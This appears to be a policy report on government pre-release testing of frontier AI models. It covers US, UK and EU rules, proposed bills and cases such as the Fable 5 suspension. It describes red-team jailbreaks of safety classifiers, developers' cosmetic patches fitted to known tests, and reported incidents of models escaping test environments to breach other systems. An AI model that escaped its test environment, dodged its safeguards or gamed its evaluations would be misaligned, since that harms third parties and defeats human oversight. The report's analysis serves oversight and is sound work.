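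Each round reveals part of the list, however. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from specialising. With 1,000 possible tasks, that limit is 9% of its maximum after ten rounds of 10 tasks, and 50% after ten rounds of 100. But a score based on 10 tasks is about three times as noisy as one based on 100. They conclude that a reviewer must keep adding new kinds of task, because fresh questions of the same kinds only delay the problem. They assume that the developer's training always produces real improvement in what it targets, so their analysis doesn't cover cosmetic changes.

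A held-back final test is the strongest check, but it works fully only once. If Wren fails and Tamarack may try again, Tamarack has learned something even from the bare result. The institute can prepare a second final test, or reuse the first and reveal only whether Wren passed. With two or three rounds, the yes-or-no calculation suggests that reuse is tolerable if the test is large.

### From experiments to a government review

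A government institute with a 30-day review window might see two versions of a model, so it is unlikely to face the thousands of submissions to one leaderboard that worried competition organisers. Its difficulties are that its tests may be small, its feedback may be much more detailed than a leaderboard's, and the developer has a launch date.

The statistical guarantees also assume that the test is a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. An institute's experts write their prompts in advance and can't include all the new ones that users will keep inventing. A reusable holdout can stop Tamarack from fitting Wren to the institute's forty prompts, but it can't make those prompts representative of what people will try after launch.

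The agents' success in Chen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that repeated revision can produce real repairs when several different tests have to improve together and the questions stay hidden. But the agents mostly worked on models far smaller than a frontier model and had no product to sell, so their success is weak evidence of what a company would do if it could choose between three weeks of retraining and an afternoon's patch. On Chatbot Arena, where companies had commercial stakes, they made heavy use of private tries when the rules allowed it.

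A limit on submissions would not stop Tamarack from doing the same on its own computers. Once it has the fourteen prompts that worked, it can try them on as many versions of Wren as it likes, and the institute will see only the version that Tamarack sends back.

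## The rules for testing AI models before release

Where Tamarack does business determines whether a testing institute sees Wren and what can follow from the institute's findings. No federal law in the United States requires developers to show a model to the government before release. The European Union requires a report on the most powerful models but doesn't require developers to wait for permission. Several American politicians have proposed bills that would add a binding decision, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

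### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally enforceable. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

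In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, as Tamarack did with Wren. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. One stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI supplies findings and the developer decides what to do with them.

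Outsiders see little of this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. According to the Associated Press, CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's.

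Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate process for models that are unusually good at hacking. Under Section 3, several agencies must develop a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

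A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. A May draft of the order set the period at 90 days.

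The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Tamarack gave Wren to a group of banks and hospitals a month before the general launch, it would have that month to fix any problems the government had found. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order.

The order would also miss the flaw in Wren's virus safeguards, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. If Wren were mediocre at hacking, it would not be a covered model, and Tamarack would have to ask CAISI or somebody else to test those safeguards.

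Developers have few rights to feedback. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so Tamarack could not insist on a written opinion or a second round the way a patent applicant sometimes can. Nobody can enforce the order in court either.

Under section 3(c), officials may not use this part of the order to impose mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The restriction does not affect the government's powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer may reasonably doubt that cooperation is entirely voluntary.

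The Congressional Research Service identified three ways in which dangerous models could go undetected: major developers might refuse to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also warned that federal computer systems could become a target if they held sensitive details about the models.

### The unpublished framework

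Agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. A White House official said the agencies had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of reporting by the news site Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details of the finished version on the day the White House was due to brief them. People expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way.

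The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Companies do not have to publish the results or disclose that they took part. Tportal reported that officials intended to share the criteria for covered models and the testing method only with the developers and researchers who need them.

There is a good reason to hide the test questions, but less reason to keep the procedure secret. If Tamarack knew how long a review takes, who reads the findings and whether it may resubmit, it could plan a real fix, but the information would not help it fake one. The FDA publishes its procedures in detail but keeps its advice to each company confidential. Secrecy is also likely to hurt smaller developers most, because companies that missed the briefing may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

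Another weakness is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI companies for money, act as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final say. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An additional assessor would use up some of the 30 days, though the centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and government contracts.

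Even a perfect secret test may not change what a developer does, because failing it may have few consequences. Under the order, the government does not block the release and does not have to publish the result. A developer may still want to please agencies that could become customers. In a separate memorandum in June, the president told national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the prospect of such sales weighs against a launch date.

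### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

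The auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, not whether a model is safe to release. At Tamarack, an auditor might confirm that staff test the classifier every week and record its failures, without trying the thriller prompt. The board committee's duty is more useful because it must make sure problems get fixed, but nothing in the four commitments requires a release to wait for the fixes.

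The accord also lets the company choose its auditor. It creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The record of the credit rating agencies suggests that letting companies choose their auditors is risky, although a board committee with no stake in the launch date could make an auditor less dependent on the managers who want to launch.

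President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) observed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep every promise and still release several models before an auditor reported.

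Some American states have gone further and made certain duties compulsory. *United States*, Tam's guide for developers and their business partners, lists a California law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These duties may make developers more careful, but they don't provide an outside opinion on a particular model while the developer can still change it.

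### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also tests models by agreement and leaves the release decision to the developer. It has a larger budget than CAISI and can test more thoroughly, but it has no more power over a launch. The two institutes have worked together on feedback since the 2024 agreements, which can save a developer in a hurry from answering two separate rounds of questions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce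 the risks it finds. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that it meets these duties. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing risks, and then a Model Report for each model that the Act covers. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If it sends an interim report at launch, it can send the full one up to 15 business days later. Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

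The AI Office doesn't have to answer before the launch. It can ask for more information. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer changes that the Commission can then make legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

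For Wren, the European and American systems have almost opposite gaps. CAISI would tell Tamarack about the thriller jailbreak before the launch, but only if Tamarack chose to let it examine Wren. In Europe, Tamarack would have to test Wren and account for the risk, but it might launch on the day it sent the report and hear the AI Office's objections months later. The threat of a fine would give Tamarack a reason to look for flaws itself. A later recall would do little if Wren were an open-weight model.

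### Bills that would add a binding decision

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government set enforceable safety standards and to require independent testing both before companies use a model internally and before they sell it. They objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

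In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Both would use independent verification organisations to do the testing. If developers could choose and pay these organisations, the testers would face some of the same pressures as rating agencies, though a regulator that made its own final decision would provide a check.

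The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who work inside Tamarack might also see the versions of Wren that it tried and discarded, which an outside institute normally cannot. That would make it easier to tell whether Tamarack had fixed a problem or had made ten attempts and picked the one that happened to test well.

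Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of these three proposals. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in the middle of 2028. But the commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has the most precise timetable, and would normally require developers to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. It would examine whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which would cover Wren's virus flaw. The developer would need another review after substantially modifying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the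 model anyway, MeriTalk reported.

This default protects developers from an office that never answers, but it also means that a shortage of NSA staff could put flawed models on the market. The FDA does the opposite, and a drug company must wait for approval even if the agency is late. The difference is large for a developer that loses money every week it waits. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer knows that the wait will end within about 60 days, and it has little reason to volunteer evidence that might take reviewers longer to study.

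Review before public release can also come too late. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that used an unreleased model. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to that breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would better address the problem because its reviews start before internal use.

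Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from an AI developer. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that models be tested independently for safety, that the government have the power to block a model, and that companies possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks a slowdown is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

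If a rule applied to every company, each could lose less business by delaying a release. Tamarack would lose fewer customers while it retrained its classifier if its rival's next model were also waiting for review. A given fine or fee would then have more influence on whether Tamarack made a real repair or a cosmetic change. Tamarack could still lose customers during its review, because a rival could keep selling a current model that had already been cleared.

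### The arrangements compared

The first four rows below describe arrangements that can give a developer feedback but require no clearance. The European rules require no clearance either, though the Commission can act against a model later. The last four rows are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who starts the review? | Who tests? | Who decides on release? | Can the government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
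| CAISI agreements | The developer and CAISI, by agreement | CAISI, with other agencies | The developer | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer, if it chooses | Federal agencies | The developer | No |
| White House accord | The developer | Its own staff and an auditor it hires | The developer | No |
| UK AISI testing | The developer and UK AISI, by agreement | UK AISI | The developer | No |
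| EU AI Act and code | The law, above a threshold | The developer and usually outside evaluators | The developer | It can restrict or recall a model |
| American AI Security Act | The law | The NSA | The developer, normally after following the NSA's recommendations | Yes, unless the NSA is late |
| FRONTIER Act | The law | Independent organisations | The developer, unless the regulator objects | Yes |
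| MONITOR Act | The law | Independent organisations | The regulator | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | The law | Government evaluators | The developer, within government standards | Yes |

The existing arrangements leave several of the other design choices to the people involved. The executive order and the accord don't set a number of revision rounds, so the launch date usually determines how many there are. How specific the feedback is depends on what the reviewer is willing to reveal. The order's classified benchmark is a held-back test, and NIST started a programme in July that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Reviewers can also change their minds. This would be more harmful to developers if reviewers had the power to block a release, because a regulator could refuse clearance over a flaw it hadn't mentioned before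 the developer made repairs.

### The case for and against approval regulation

Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposed requiring the largest AI projects to get approval twice, once before large-scale training and again before release. The first approval would let a regulator object to a plan before the developer had spent most of its money, much as the FDA can object to a badly designed trial. It would also deal with some of the dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company. Salvador acknowledged serious difficulties, including developers that release models without permission, unreliable tests, and the burden on projects that turn out to be safe.

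The main argument for requiring approval is that the reviewer can refuse a product when the developer would rather not repair it. In the earlier model of repeated tries, far fewer flawed products reached the market when the reviewer had this power than when it could only advise. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does.

Daniel Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for many years, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly. One reason is that the regulated product is hard to define. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, whereas a developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions within weeks. Gottheimer's bill has this problem too, since somebody will have to define its phrase "substantial modifications".

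Carpenter and Ezell also pointed to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs in patients like those who took part, but no comparable trial can estimate how often criminals will try to misuse Wren or predict what new methods they will devise. AI can also harm people who never used the product. Responsibility is often divided, since one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may build it into an agent, so approving the first company's model addresses only part of the risk.

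These objections are stronger against a general certificate of safety than against a narrow power to refuse clearance. Nobody can test Wren against everything people might do with it, but an institute can check whether disguised questions about dangerous viruses still get past Wren's classifier. A regulator could make clearance depend on a few such tests and give non-binding advice about the rest. The developer would then have to fix the flaws that reviewers can measure well, and the regulator would not have to claim to understand all the others. But this would create the distortion that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson described, with developers putting too much work into the tests that decide clearance and too little into everything else.

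## Cases of government feedback on AI models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described changes they made after advice from government testers. In June 2026, the US government went beyond advice when it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

### Joint testing in 2025

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can browse websites and operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff got early access to learn how it worked, and later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. Its staff then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent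 itself, and the full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The feedback clearly improved ChatGPT Agent, but the case shows little about how a company responds to feedback under commercial pressure. The product had already been released, so the repair did not delay a launch. The repair also took only a day, so the company had almost nothing to gain from making a cosmetic change instead.

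UK AISI's work with OpenAI is more informative because it covered two launches. From May 2025, the institute tried to get past the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week until after the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, fixed the way it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

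ChatGPT Agent went through four rounds of testing and patching before its launch on 17 July, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. A universal jailbreak gets a model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the testers the updated system for further testing. It therefore launched the product before the testers had checked the final version.

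OpenAI also used UK AISI's jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. Because the engineers had already seen these attacks, a better score on them is weak evidence that the system would stop new ones. UK AISI's later attempts to find new jailbreaks are stronger evidence. Towards the end, its staff needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they triggered many warnings while developing them. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who did the same. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

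Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its classifiers before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, many involving disguised harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

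The redesign is the clearest example of a real repair in these accounts. But Anthropic gave no failure rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The testers also kept finding problems. They built a system that automatically refines attacks, and had recently used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

In all of this work, the companies decided what to change and when to launch. They also gave the reviewers help that real attackers don't get. Anthropic showed them its classifiers' scores as they worked, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned the reviewers' accounts. The reviewers could therefore find flaws sooner, including some that few attackers would have found.

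### Tests without a public record

The institutes left it to the companies to tell the public about this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

These accounts establish that government feedback has sometimes changed a product, but not how often. The minister responsible, Narayan (2025), stated in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Nobody has published a list of what the reviewers found in each evaluation and what the developer did about it. If 40 evaluations had each produced one serious finding and the companies had described five repairs, the share of findings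 that were repaired could be anywhere from one in eight to all.

The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because a company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it disputed or left until after the launch. Even the detailed accounts have gaps. OpenAI described the changes it made in response to some of UK AISI's reports, but did not say how many reports led to no changes.

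Members of Parliament have had trouble learning more about UK AISI's work. In January 2026, one asked whether other leading developers had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests. That September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

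The 2026 cases, by contrast, became public because customers lost access to a model or could not get it at launch. The record therefore contains fixes that companies were willing to describe and disputes too large to hide. It would omit a case in which a developer quietly ignored a serious finding.

### Anthropic's Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep everyone else from using those abilities.

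Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both models, and had used it to identify risks. Anthropic made the decision to launch, and the changes the two governments advised it to make do not appear to be public.

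Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic, the department did not give specific details of its concern in the letter.

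The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's own tests, all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Security specialists who wrote to the department also pointed out that other models had such capabilities, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The specialists were not neutral, because they wanted the models back for defensive work, but many of them used the rival models every day.

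The government has explained its side only briefly. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the department had acted on an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working on standards for security assessments. When the controls ended, he credited coordination between Anthropic and the government, according to GovCon Wire.

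There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so if the safeguards failed broadly, anyone could have had one of the world's most capable hacking tools. An official who has just learned of a narrow jailbreak cannot know within hours whether someone will extend it. But the order was a poor fit for the problem. The department was using its power over exports, which concerns foreigners' access to a technology, so the order did not prohibit access by an American criminal, for whom the jailbreak would have worked just as well.

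Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop described an agreement with the department to release the models with the new protections, so the clearance was in practice conditional.

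The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but Anthropic did not say how many more. The figure matters because a classifier that flagged every request would also block Amazon's technique every time. Fable 5 already blocked many harmless requests by design, and users had complained. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless request is flagged gets an answer from a weaker model and a notice explaining the change.

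It is hard to tell how much of the underlying problem the new classifier fixed. The 99% figure covers only the technique that prompted the order, much as Tamarack might report that Wren now blocks the fourteen thriller prompts. CAISI's retest is better evidence because the institute could try other approaches, but outsiders cannot tell how many it tried without seeing the results. If Anthropic was right that the original finding was harmless, there was little to fix, and programmers lost some use of the model for a small gain in safety.

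### The value of feedback before a reversal

Anthropic received the order despite weeks of joint testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the order, is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI. The department therefore helped test the safeguards before launch and withdrew the model three days after launch. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the order came before the government could have set up the classified testing process in Executive Order 14409.

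Careful testing can still miss flaws that are discovered later. If testers make 10,000 attempts to break a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If users then make a million similar attempts in the first three days, as many as 300 could succeed. The testers of Fable 5 had reported finding no universal jailbreak, but many narrow ones could still exist, and Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find some.

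The FDA can go back on a trial design it has agreed to, but it must first give the company its reasons in writing and offer a meeting. Anthropic, by contrast, got an order that took effect immediately and, by its account, had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

Feedback still helps a developer find flaws even if the government may override it within days, because a flaw that Anthropic fixed in May stayed fixed in June. But such feedback is a much less reliable sign that a launch can go ahead, so a developer has less reason to wait for it.

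The threat of a withdrawal might make up for this by giving developers a reason to find flaws themselves. Suppose Tamarack faces no fee or fine but loses eighteen days of sales if the government discovers the flaw after release. With the other figures from the earlier calculation unchanged, the real repair is cheaper only if more than about 90% of flawed releases lead to a withdrawal. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the cost of delay, so the threshold is the same however much a week of delay costs the developer. The calculation leaves out lasting damage to the company's reputation, which could cost more than the lost sales.

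The threat of withdrawal also works only if serious flaws are more likely to trigger it than trivial ones. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The thriller jailbreak would rate as more serious on effort, since a single prompt often works, but its overall severity would depend on how much information about viruses Wren could provide that a criminal could not find elsewhere.

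Such a scale would let a government say in advance what would make it reverse a decision. But the companies writing it would benefit from low scores. A public body could agree to the criteria and still do its own scoring.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff available during the tests. When someone finds a significant jailbreak, Anthropic will share the new safeguard so that officials can test it independently. These promises could make a second revision round routine, but they are voluntary too. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

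### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The article relies on an unnamed source, who said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

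The table shows how closely the two cases overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
| 12 June | The government orders the suspension, and Anthropic disables both | |
| 25 June | | News of the government's request appears |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5 | OpenAI starts a limited preview |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
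| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces the public launch |
| 9 July | | Date set for the public launch |

Officials had already seen the model's abilities, but no government finding about a particular flaw became public. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk. It had found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. The government therefore applied a stricter standard than OpenAI did, or at least acted more cautiously.

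The government's advice changed the release plan for GPT-5.6, but nothing published so far links it to a change in the model. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI gave officials the customers' names and the officials responded with feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria for acceptable customers were unclear.

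OpenAI used the preview to keep testing, and asked customers to report safeguards that blocked legitimate work. CAISI did more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch came about two weeks after the preview began. A limited release like this can be a useful time to revise a model, because the developer earns some money while it makes changes and sees how real customers use the product. For a company in a hurry, it is also less of a setback than a complete delay.

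OpenAI and the government gave different accounts of who had decided to limit the preview. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing so at the government's request, as the best route to a wider release within weeks. It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

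In July, a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

Both accounts can be literally true. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it received the request less than two weeks after the government had used a different power to take a rival's best model off the market. OpenAI might well have treated the request as a condition. Its explanation fits this reading, since a limited release would hardly be the best path to a wide one if OpenAI had been free to release the model widely that day. OpenAI may instead have simply wanted good relations with a large customer. The source for the June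 article said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

Critics called the result an informal licensing system, objecting mainly that a company refused permission would have no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal. In July, after the launch, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the lists of partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official again called participation voluntary. In August, the senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

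An openly binding rule would in some ways suit developers better than non-binding feedback. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company gets the reasons in writing and can ask for a hearing. A developer that agrees to a government request has officially made its own choice, so it has no government decision to challenge.

### The order of American and British tests

The last case concerns which government tests a model first. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Many later articles repeat Politico's report, but *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold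 models from UK agency*, in Business Standard, says a British official separately confirmed it to Bloomberg.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If a new model can find flaws in government software, a few weeks' head start would let agencies patch some of them while fewer people have access to the model.

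Anthropic had already launched one model, Mythos 5.1, without giving UK AISI access. The 1 September launch was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access at the time of release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch. The published accounts do not establish whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request or for its own reasons.

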